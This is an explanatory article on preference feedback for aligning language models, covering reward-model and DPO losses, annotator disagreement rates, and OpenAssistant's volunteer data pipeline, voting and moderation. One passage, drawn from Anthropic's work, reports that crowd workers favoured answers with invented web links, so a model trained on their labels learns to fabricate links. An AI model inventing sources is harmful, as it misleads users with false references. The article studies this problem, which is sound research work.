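# Preference feedback from volunteers and crowd workers for aligning language models: noise, voting and the OpenAssistant project

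## How human comparisons train a model, and how often they are wrong

Preference feedback is a way of training language models on people's judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. Developers use it because a good answer is easier to recognise than to define. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, or which of two refusals is more tactful, even though nobody can write a formula for either quality. The people who choose, known as annotators, often disagree with each other and sometimes pick the worse answer. Models trained on their choices still improve, which raises the question of how many bad labels are too many and what developers should do about them.

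A language model is first trained to continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, and human comparisons have been a central part of that training since 2022.

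### From two answers to a trained model

The standard method has three steps and comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Suppose a user writes that their tomato plant's leaves are turning yellow and asks what to do.

In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator writes a good answer, and the model learns to imitate it along with thousands of others. In the second step, the model produces its own answers. Answer A identifies overwatering, the most likely cause, and explains how to test the soil with a finger. Answer B lists nine possible causes, recommends a fertiliser and ends with a link to a gardening page that does not exist. An annotator prefers A, and the two answers with that label make up a preference pair. In the third step, the developer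 uses many such pairs to train the model to give the kind of answer people choose. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reward model to score answers, then adjusted the language model to produce high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

InstructGPT used only about 13,000 prompts for the first step and 33,000 for the comparisons. To save time, annotators ranked four to nine answers at once, and each ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. But an annotator who mistakenly ranks the best of nine answers last gets eight pairs wrong. Even so, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

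A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If tomato answers A and B score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability of choosing A is 0.73. The formula therefore predicts some votes for the lower-scoring answer, in this case 27 out of 100.

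Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the quantity to minimise is

$$L_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, $D$ the collection of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that collection, $\log$ the natural logarithm, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with its adjustable parameters $\phi$. A correct label on the tomato pair, with its gap of 1, costs 0.31, and a flipped label costs 1.31. The flipped label also pulls on the scores harder, by a factor of 2.7, because it contradicts what the model has already learned. One bad label can thus offset between two and three good ones on a similar pair.

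*Direct Preference Optimization* also introduced a shortcut, DPO, that dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that answer. $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The other symbols mean the same as before. The score now measures how much more probable the answer is under the model than under the reference copy.

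Neither loss has a term for who gave the label or how sure that person was. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow the same distribution, centred on zero, for every prompt and every pair. These assumptions treat a specialist and a bored beginner as interchangeable draws from one population, and they leave out errors that most annotators share. Mistakes are also hard to detect in reward modelling because a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to learn from similarities between pairs. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons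 among 130 models when the paper was written.

### Why a label goes wrong

Annotators sometimes mislabel a comparison because they misread it, click the wrong button, or skim, since careful work pays no more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour.

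Other annotators try hard but lack the knowledge or time to check the answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowd workers comparing answers for Anthropic were told that lying is not helpful. They still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which the paper calls probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. Such errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because careless mistakes can favor either answer, while a link that looks real attracts almost everyone who does not click on it. A model trained on such labels learns to invent links.

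A third source is the close call, where two answers are about equally good but the annotator has to choose one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured this by asking ten people to judge the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but people who contradict themselves this often will also disagree with each other, even when they share the same principles. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs with ties allowed, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer, rather than between opposite preferences.

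Finally, annotators can differ because they want different things. One gardener wants a quick fix and prefers answer A, another wants the full list of causes, and neither is mistaken. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, which is evidence that taste plays a part.

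A single label does not show which of these causes produced it, but discussion between annotators can. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. In the cases they discussed, agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their disagreement apparently arose because one reader had missed something, though colleagues may also agree out of politeness.

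### Wrong by whose judgement

A noise rate is the share of labels that differ from a reference judgement, so interpreting it requires knowing the reference. This may be an expert's opinion, a majority vote or the score of a stronger reward model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which also tests the effect of deliberately adding noise to training data, collects published rates for both reward models and human labels in a table and puts the overall range at 20 to 40%. For reward models, the rates run from about 21% on summaries of Reddit posts to about 37% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. For human labels on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chat assistants, the table gives 19 to 37%. Gao and colleagues attribute these labels to crowd workers.

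The original figures are in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and they measure how often two annotators disagreed, not how often either was wrong. The annotators were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts. Pairs of them agreed on 63% of votes with ties included and 81% without, which gives the 37% and 19% disagreement rates. The table's entry for AI judges on the same benchmark, 15 to 34%, matches the rate at which GPT-4 disagreed with those same annotators, so the table treats the annotators' votes as noisy in one row and as correct in the next.

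Suppose one of two replies is actually better, and two annotators trying to identify it each err independently with probability $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. If they agree 81% of the time, each has an error rate of about 11%, not 19%. The true error rate can be higher if they tend to make the same mistakes, since two annotators who both fall for the dead link agree but are both wrong. We can therefore infer little about accuracy from an agreement rate without knowing whether annotators make the same mistakes.

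With that caution, the published agreement rates are these:

| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Screened contractors with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Unscreened contractors with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Anthropic researchers with crowd workers | about 63% |
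| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 2023 | Mostly graduate students with each other, ties left out | 81% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2026 | Experts with each other | 71.4% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the entries by agreement. At OpenAI, contractors who skipped the screening test agreed more often than those who were screened. The test selected people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful content, and such people may well see more to disagree about. Anthropic's 63% is the only figure that compares annotators with the developer's own researchers. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, the noise rate is 37%. The figure rests on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were harder than average. However, their dataset already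 excluded every pair for which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, so the closest calls were removed before agreement was measured.

The experts of 2026 agreed about as often as the annotators of 2020, perhaps partly because the models had improved. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human choices less accurately when both answers were good, and they expected the best answers to be the hardest to tell apart.

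### Who the annotators are

Volunteers work unpaid because a project interests them, as they did for OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chat assistant. They have little reason to rush for money, but nobody hires them, and a project can train or correct them only as much as they will accept. Lambert lists as an open question in the field how their preferences compare with those of paid professionals.

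Crowd workers do small paid tasks through a platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Paying per task rewards speed, and oversight is often light. Early in Anthropic's data collection, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues vetted these workers by reading samples of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge well, but did not check their labels for accuracy. Language models are now an alternative to crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers general text annotation and not preference pairs, language models agreed with human coders more closely than crowd workers did in 11 of 14 cases.

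Contractors are hired and trained for the job. OpenAI recruited about 40 for InstructGPT, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. He puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and says a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars and lasts about six weeks. Closer supervision also changes whose preferences the labels express. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a project manager or client often decides which values the annotators should apply.

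Ordinary users judge answers in passing, by voting on Chatbot Arena or pressing a thumbs-up button. They get no training and almost no supervision, but unlike other raters, they asked the question and know what they meant by it. Their votes do not look especially erratic. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters 87% of the time and with MT-Bench's graduate students 85% of the time, although the two groups judged answers to different questions.

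Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. If that holds for volunteers and crowd workers, their errors should largely cancel, but the dead links are a reason to doubt it. People disagree about what to do with the labels, depending on whether they think the errors cancel and how much noise they think training can tolerate. Some would combine votes, because they think many fallible annotators judge the same answers better together than any of them does alone. Others would filter the labels, because they think a smaller, reliable set trains a better model than a large set with many bad labels. Others would keep the disagreement, because they think a split vote contains information about what people value that a single label loses, though *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that some labels express no preference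 at all.

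## How OpenAssistant collected, checked and ranked its data

OpenAssistant began in early 2023 as an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT with volunteer labour. Its founders included Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber with a large following, and Christoph Schuhmann, a founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. They had no way to hire and train annotators as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. In the project description, they warned of "unreliable potentially malicious users" and planned to collect several independent votes on every ranking. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that more than 13,500 volunteers eventually used. The system relies mainly on combining votes, with some filtering by moderators and software.

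The original plan copied InstructGPT's three steps, so volunteers would have ranked answers sampled from a model. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* explains that they instead ranked replies written by other volunteers. The same reply could then serve both as an example to imitate and as one side of a preference pair. The drawback is that the reward model learns mostly from human mistakes, but RLHF uses it to score a language model's answers, which may go wrong in other ways. Model-written messages made up only about 5% of the first release.

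### A conversation in small pieces

OpenAssistant stored its data as conversation trees. Each tree starts with one opening prompt, from which several replies can branch. Follow-up messages branch from those replies, and the roles of prompter and assistant alternate with each level. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is a conversation, which Köpf and colleagues call a thread.

OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of design slides from the weeks before launch, illustrates this with a request to learn chess. The assistant replies that chess is an ancient game, and the prompter asks for the best move. The three possible replies are a question about the state of the game, a recommendation of "e4", and an answer that begins with "It depends". All three respond to the same conversation, so people can compare them directly.

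No volunteer had to write a whole conversation. The website handed out single steps, and volunteers could choose a type of task or let the software pick one according to what the project needed. Someone who left after five minutes still left behind a finished piece of work. There were five main kinds of task:

- **Write a prompt.** The volunteer opens a new tree with a question or request.
- **Reply as the assistant.** The volunteer answers the latest message, often after looking things up. This took the most effort, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.
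- **Reply as the prompter.** The volunteer continues the conversation by asking for clarification, following up or changing direction. Variety mattered more here than polish.
- **Label a message.** The volunteer says whether a message is spam, ticks any problems such as hate speech or private information, and rates qualities such as politeness and creativity on five-point scales.
- **Rank replies.** The volunteer drags two or more replies to the same message into order, best first, and can also mark all of them as factually incorrect.

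Because of this division of labour, the person who asked a question usually did not judge the answers. A beginner who asks for the best chess move may want an opening to memorise, while a stranger ranking the replies may assume that a game is already under way. Adding more votes from strangers does not necessarily show what the beginner meant.

### One prompt from submission to export

Suppose a volunteer submits the chess prompt, which starts a new tree. The software gives every tree a state, which determines what tasks the tree can generate. LAION's *Get Message Tree State* lists ten states, and a successful tree passes through most of them.

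The prompt first enters `initial_prompt_review`, where three volunteers label it. A bad opening prompt would waste the work that follows, which Köpf and colleagues estimate at up to several dozen tasks. If the reviewers reject the prompt, the tree moves to `aborted_low_grade` and stops.

An accepted prompt can then go to `prompt_lottery_waiting`. Volunteers liked writing prompts so much that they produced far more than the project could use, so the software drew a limited number at random. This kept the workload balanced but did not select better prompts. When the project released its first dataset, 52,159 prompts were still waiting, nearly five for every completed tree. Köpf and colleagues describe the draw as coming before the review, but OpenAssistant's list of exported files includes prompts that had passed review and were still waiting. For those prompts at least, the review came first.

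If the software draws the chess prompt, the tree enters the `growing` state. Volunteers write replies and follow-ups, and three others review each new message. When assigning writing tasks, the software favours messages with fewer than two replies, because people need at least two replies to compare.

Once the tree is large enough, it moves to `ranking`, or to `backlog_ranking` if it has to wait. The software takes trees out of the backlog when a language has fewer than 20 active ranking tasks. After three volunteers have ranked each set of replies, the tree becomes `ready_for_scoring`. The software then merges the three rankings into one and marks the tree `ready_for_export`, or `scoring_failed` if the merge fails. Trees stopped along the way are marked `halted_by_moderator`.

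The main published settings were these:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per message | 3 | Number of volunteers who check each prompt or reply |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.6 | Review score needed to keep a message |
| Replies per message | At most 2 | Limits the branching of the tree |
| Prompter replies | 1 | Number of follow-ups collected for each assistant reply |
| Maximum depth | 5 | Limits the length of a conversation |
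| Goal tree size | 9 | Number of messages to collect for each tree |
| Required rankings | 3 | Number of rankings that each reply must take part in |
| Red flags | More than 4 | Deletes a reply, or aborts the tree if the flags are on its opening prompt |
| Skipped replies | More than 25 | Halts the tree if too many volunteers decline to answer a message |

With these values, an evenly grown tree has one prompt, two replies, one follow-up to each reply and two replies to each follow-up, which makes nine messages. Volunteers write the nine messages and do 27 reviews and nine rankings, so four-fifths of their 45 tasks are checking and ranking. The tree yields three preference pairs, one from each pair of competing replies, and six example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Each preference pair took far more work than at OpenAI, where a single ranking could yield 36.

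The table shows the settings at only one point in time, since Köpf and colleagues changed them during collection and did not publish the earlier values. Some traces of the changes remain. The published settings allow 1,000 waiting prompts per language, or 35,000 across the dataset's 35 languages, but 52,159 were waiting. The released data also contain ranks as high as 15, counting from zero, so at least one message must have received 16 replies instead of two.

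The main export holds the finished trees without spam or deleted messages. OpenAssistant recommends this file for both supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. A separate file holds the messages that reviewers rejected, so other researchers can see them.

### What three reviewers could catch

The published settings give no formula for the acceptance score. It was probably not the quality rating, because OpenAssistant's example of an exported message passed review with an average quality rating of only 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the three reviewers had marked that message as spam. If the score is the share of reviewers who do not call a message spam, two out of three (0.67) are enough to keep it and one out of three (0.33) is too few. The language label may also have counted, since OpenAssistant lists a wrong language tag as a frequent reason for deletion.

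On this reading, a careless or hostile reviewer cannot decide alone whether a message is kept. If each reviewer independently misses spam one time in five, at least two of the three miss it about one time in ten. The review works best on problems that anyone can spot, such as advertising, insults or a reply in the wrong language.

It does much less against a fluent answer that is wrong. LAION's *Guidelines* define spam as unrelated text that contributes nothing to the prompt, so a false claim about a chess opening is not spam. A reviewer who notices the mistake can give a low quality rating, but the project only stored these ratings for later use, so developers who want to remove poor answers have to choose their own cut-off. The average in the export also does not show how much the reviewers agreed. If the five points of the scale are evenly spaced, a score of 0.416 could come from ratings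 of 2, 3 and 3 or from ratings of 1, 2 and 5.

LAION tried to stop reviewers from guessing. In *Classifying an assistant reply*, its instructions for the labelling task, LAION tells volunteers to skip a reply if they cannot establish whether it is accurate. This removes some uninformed labels, provided that volunteers know when they are uninformed, but it also leaves difficult replies to whoever feels confident enough to judge them.

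More than 25 skips of a writing task halt the tree. This rule clears away prompts that nobody wants to answer, but those could include an obscure question about medieval property law as well as an incoherent one. The red-flag rule responds to active complaints, so it works faster on offensive material. However, five people can still delete a reply for bad reasons, and a plausible mistake may never attract five flags.

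### What volunteers should prefer

LAION asked volunteers to rank replies primarily by factual accuracy and helpfulness, and to place an honest "I don't know" below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. Volunteers were supposed to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, buried the answer in unnecessary detail or were hard to read, and to ignore their personal beliefs and the length of the reply.

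Shared rules like these reduce the disagreements that arise when one person rewards friendliness and another rewards precision. Under them, a volunteer who prefers a blunt answer without safety warnings should still rank it lower, so the resulting preference pair partly records LAION's policy. The rules also can't make up for missing knowledge, so someone who has never played chess can follow every instruction and still rank a bad move first.

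Reviewers were supposed to skip replies they could not check, but neither the ranking part of the guidelines nor LAION's *Ranking assistant replies*, the page that explains the task, gives the same advice. A volunteer who could not tell which of two answers was correct might rank them by tone or layout, and the data would record this as an ordinary vote. The ranking interface also showed only the start of a long reply until the volunteer clicked to expand it. LAION explained the button, but a volunteer in a hurry could still judge a long reply by its opening lines.

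LAION's guidelines asked writers to be concise, yet the page for writing replies had a progress bar intended to encourage longer messages. The instruction to rankers could stop them from rewarding length for its own sake, but they could only rank the replies that writers had submitted.

### Merging the rankings

Three volunteers may rank the same replies in three different orders, but training a reward model requires a single ranking. Köpf and colleagues combined the rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. It turns each volunteer's ranking into head-to-head votes between replies, then builds a single order from the clearest majorities.

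The method is easiest to follow when the majorities contradict each other. Suppose seven volunteers rank three replies:

| Number of ballots | Order |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 2 | C > A > B |

A beats B 5–2 because the first and last groups prefer it. B beats C 5–2 because the first and middle groups prefer it. But C beats A 4–3. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever reply is ranked first, most volunteers prefer some other reply to it.

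Ranked pairs resolves this by taking the strongest majorities first. The software draws an arrow from A to B, then one from B to C. These two results are equally strong, but their order makes no difference here. The software considers C over A last and skips it, because an arrow from C to A would close the loop. No arrow points to A, so A ranks first. With A removed, no arrow points to B, so the final ranking is A > B > C.

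This is a reasonable way to choose an order, because it overrules the narrowest majority. But if a developer turns the final order into preference pairs for training, one pair will rank A above C, although four of the seven volunteers thought the opposite. The standard loss gives this pair the same weight as one on which everybody agreed. The developer could avoid this problem by leaving out pairs whose majority the method overruled, which would lose a little data.

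With only three ballots, cycles are rarer but harder to resolve. Three replies can form a cycle only if each wins one contest 2–1 and loses another 2–1. All the majorities are then equally strong, so the outcome depends entirely on how the software breaks ties. If volunteers ranked three replies at random, a cycle would occur in one case out of 18. Real volunteers who read the replies should agree more often than chance, though close calls will sometimes produce a cycle.

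The published settings allow at most two replies to a message, so ranked pairs has only one pair to compare. A cycle is then impossible, and the method reduces to a simple majority of three votes. Ranked pairs mattered only where a message had three or more replies, as some had under the earlier settings.

Whichever form it takes, the merging step can correct one volunteer who misreads a reply or drags it to the wrong place, as long as the other two get it right. If two of the three make the same mistake, it becomes the label. Every ballot counts equally, so an expert has no more influence than someone who clicked at random. Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability and weight the votes accordingly.

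### Points and the Trollboard

OpenAssistant could not pay people for careful work, so it gave them points. Points determined volunteers' levels and their places on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Replying as the assistant earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more effort. According to Köpf and colleagues, a significant portion of the points depended on how other people later judged the work. A reply earned extra points if reviewers accepted it and others ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if reviewers called it spam or voted it down.

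The delay makes it less attractive to submit a hundred empty replies in an evening. LAION's *Get Leaderboard*, which documents the leaderboard figures, includes separate counts for accepted replies and for replies that came first, second or third. But when points depend on other volunteers, contributors are rewarded for whatever those volunteers like. If the volunteers fell for dead links, as Anthropic's workers did, contributors would earn points for inventing them. The boards also counted streaks of consecutive days, which reward people for taking part whether or not they are paying attention.

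The incentives for rankers are less clear. The leaderboard data include a total number of rankings and a number of "good" ones, but don't define "good". If a good ranking is one close to the consensus, volunteers who cared about the count had a reason to guess what others would choose. The votes would then no longer be independent, and agreement would rise without any gain in accuracy.

Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received. The moderators were also volunteers, and users far outnumbered them, so the list helped them focus on the most likely offenders. Köpf and colleagues considered it effective, but they did not publish how many trolls it exposed or missed.

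The Trollboard is good at finding people who misbehave often and in public. A user who posts one bad message a month will not rise far on it, and a group of users could push an innocent person up the list by reporting everything that person writes. It is also poor at finding people who rank badly, because volunteers could label and report each other's messages but not each other's rankings. Someone who only ranked at random would have given them little to report.

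Human moderators reviewed messages that users had reported or labelled as hate speech, sexual content or private information, and could delete one message or everything a user had written. Deleted messages were left out of the training export but stayed in the database, so moderators could undo a mistake. People can recognise sarcasm or a coordinated campaign, which a threshold on flags cannot detect. However, moderators mostly saw messages that somebody had already flagged, so a polite, well-formatted but false answer in a language with few active volunteers had a good chance of never reaching them.

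### Answers pasted from ChatGPT

ChatGPT was only a few months old when OpenAssistant started collecting data, and volunteers could earn points quickly by pasting in its answers. LAION forbade this, partly because chatbot providers' terms of service often ruled out such use. Pasted answers would also have defeated the purpose of a dataset written by people, because a model trained on them would learn to imitate ChatGPT.

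Most of the other safeguards were badly suited to catching pasted ChatGPT answers, because they depended on other volunteers disliking a contribution, and ChatGPT's answers were often fluent, polite and well organised. A pasted reply could pass three reviews, win its ranking and collect the points for first place. LAION told reviewers to mark down machine-written text and suggested detectors such as ZeroGPT, but warned that these tools can flag human writing and miss machine-written text. Trusting a detector too much would therefore penalise honest writers, but reviewers who ignored it would have to judge by their impression of the style.

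The project also searched the text for phrases that suggest a copied chatbot answer, such as "as a large language model" and a reference to a knowledge cutoff in September 2021. It removed the messages that contained them, banned users it caught pasting such answers and deleted their contributions. This search is easy to run and catches people who copy without reading, but it misses anyone who deletes the first sentence of the answer.

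The search could also flag volunteers who had written their own answers. On subjects such as medicine and law, LAION asked volunteers to remind the user that the assistant, as a language model, can be wrong, so a volunteer who followed this request could have written nearly the same phrase that the search looked for. The project acknowledged that some ChatGPT text would remain and that users of the dataset might need to filter it further. It did not estimate how much remained, and the labels can't be used to find out, because a good pasted answer and a good human one would have received similar ratings.

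## What OpenAssistant's data and models showed, and why the project ended

OpenAssistant collected the data for its first release in about three months. By 12 April 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks. They had produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings, a little under three per message. Köpf and colleagues used the data to train several models, with mixed results.

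### Many prompts, few finished conversations

Only 10,968 of the dataset's 66,497 conversation trees were complete. Another 52,159 were single prompts still waiting to be drawn in the lottery, so nearly a third of all messages were opening prompts that nobody had answered. The cleaned export for training has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages.

Volunteers could choose their tasks, and many chose to write opening prompts, the easiest kind of writing. The dataset has 69,614 assistant messages, but language models wrote up to 8,576 of them, so volunteers probably wrote about 61,000. That is roughly one answer for each opening prompt, although a finished tree of nine messages needs six answers. Volunteers probably wrote too few answers because answering took more effort, rather than because they disliked it, since many enjoyed this task most. The surplus of prompts might have been even larger if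 the software had not stopped asking for prompts in a language once too many were waiting.

Köpf and colleagues still used the extra, unanswered prompts for RLHF. A volunteer project that lets people choose their work can expect plenty of prompts but has to plan for a shortage of answers.

### Who did the work

Volunteers completed about 46 tasks on average, but a small number of very active users contributed a significant part of the dataset, much as a few crowd workers had supplied most of Anthropic's early data. Köpf and colleagues warned that these users' values and interests were probably over-represented. They also thought some users might have entered data automatically.

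Collecting three votes on every item only partly limits an enthusiast's influence. One enthusiast cannot outvote two other people on a single pair of replies, but may vote on thousands of pairs. Developers can reduce the influence of very active writers because each released message has an author ID. They can't do the same for voters, because the released messages have only a merged rank and average label scores. Without individual votes, nobody can use these files to estimate how reliable each ranker was or to tell whether a particular ranking was unanimous.

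Most of what is known about the volunteers comes from a survey that the project announced on its Discord server, an online chat community. The survey received 270 responses, equal to about 2% of the volunteers. The respondents' median age was 26, and 89.1% of them identified as male. They had varied levels of education and experience with AI, and 111 of them had never contributed to a community project.

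People who were active on Discord at the time were more likely to see the survey, and committed contributors were more likely to answer it. This bias affects the satisfaction figures most. More than 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, but people who had tried the site once and left probably didn't see the survey. Even among respondents, 41% found the tasks repetitive. The share of men is also uncertain, though a group of mostly young men is plausible for a project that grew out of YouTube and the open-source community.

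Such a group could pass its values on to a model. Köpf and colleagues gave political questionnaires to one model trained with their data and found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, though they call this result very preliminary. A model can also give varied answers because it is inconsistent, so the test is weak evidence about whether the volunteers' views affected it.

The mix of languages depended heavily on who publicised the project. By OpenAssistant's count, the first release had 71,956 messages in English (45%), 43,061 in Spanish (27%) and 9,089 in Russian (6%). The other 32 languages made up less than a quarter of the data. English led because the project began among English-speaking developers. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community, and they thank Carlos Santana, a Spanish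 YouTuber, for promoting the site.

Even when people contributed in a smaller language, their work often remained unfinished. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, which describes the final data from November 2023, gives counts for all trees and for finished ones:

| Language | Messages in all trees | Messages in finished trees | Share in finished trees |
|---|---|---|---|
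| Russian | 15,990 | 13,935 | 87% |
| English | 85,115 | 64,513 | 76% |
| Spanish | 47,513 | 28,199 | 59% |
| Korean | 1,635 | 24 | 1% |

A finished tree takes about 45 tasks, so a language with few active volunteers can easily collect prompts without ever having enough people to answer, review and rank. Requiring several votes per item improves the labels when there are many volunteers, but with few it can mean that almost nothing gets finished.

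### What moderation removed

Köpf and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 retained ones in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. The deleted messages averaged 4.6% for toxicity, compared with 1.0% for the retained ones. Deleted messages also scored higher for insults, threats, obscenity, attacks on identity and sexually explicit content.

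These are average scores, not shares of toxic messages. The same gap would appear if one deleted message in 27 scored 100% and the rest scored the same as retained messages. So most deletions probably had little to do with toxicity. Köpf and colleagues mention factual errors and poor grammar as possible reasons, along with a rule that deletes every reply below a deleted message.

The result is good evidence that volunteers and moderators removed offensive text more often than other text, but it doesn't show how much they missed. Retained messages outnumbered deleted ones by about 21 to 1, so they could include many toxic messages and still have a low average toxicity.

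Detoxify scores also cannot show whether the retained answers were true, because Detoxify responds to wording. A polite answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine would get a low toxicity score. Checking accuracy would require experts to read a sample of retained answers, and Köpf and colleagues report no such check. In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, but they were the people whose judgement was in question.

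### What the models gained

Köpf and colleagues fine-tuned models from three open families, Pythia, Falcon and Meta's LLaMA, and compared them on four measures. The first is an average over seven standard tests of reading, common sense and science. Vicuna Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons of models' answers, judged by a language model. OpenAI Evals is a mixed collection of tests, and HumanEval measures how often a model writes a working program from a description. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions.

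| Model | Standard tests | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, before fine-tuning | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia-12B, SFT | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon-40B, before fine-tuning | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon-40B, SFT on top-ranked threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, SFT on mixed datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-65B, before fine-tuning | 67.24 | – | – | – |
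| LLaMA-30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B, RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

According to the paper, models trained on OpenAssistant data consistently outperform their baselines, but Pythia did not improve on the standard tests, where its score went from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon gained about two points. A fine-tuned LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters beat an untuned one with 65 billion, which is impressive, but the table has no score for the untuned 30-billion version, so readers can't tell from it how much the fine-tuning added.

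The standard tests are also a poor measure of OpenAssistant's goal, which was for volunteers to teach a model to hold a helpful conversation. The tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning that a model acquires before fine-tuning. Köpf and colleagues left the untuned models out of the other three columns because those tests don't suit models that haven't learned to follow instructions. That is reasonable, but it leaves no before-and-after comparison of how well the models converse.

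An Elo rating makes it possible to estimate a win rate. With a rating difference of $d$ points, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A gap of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 64%.

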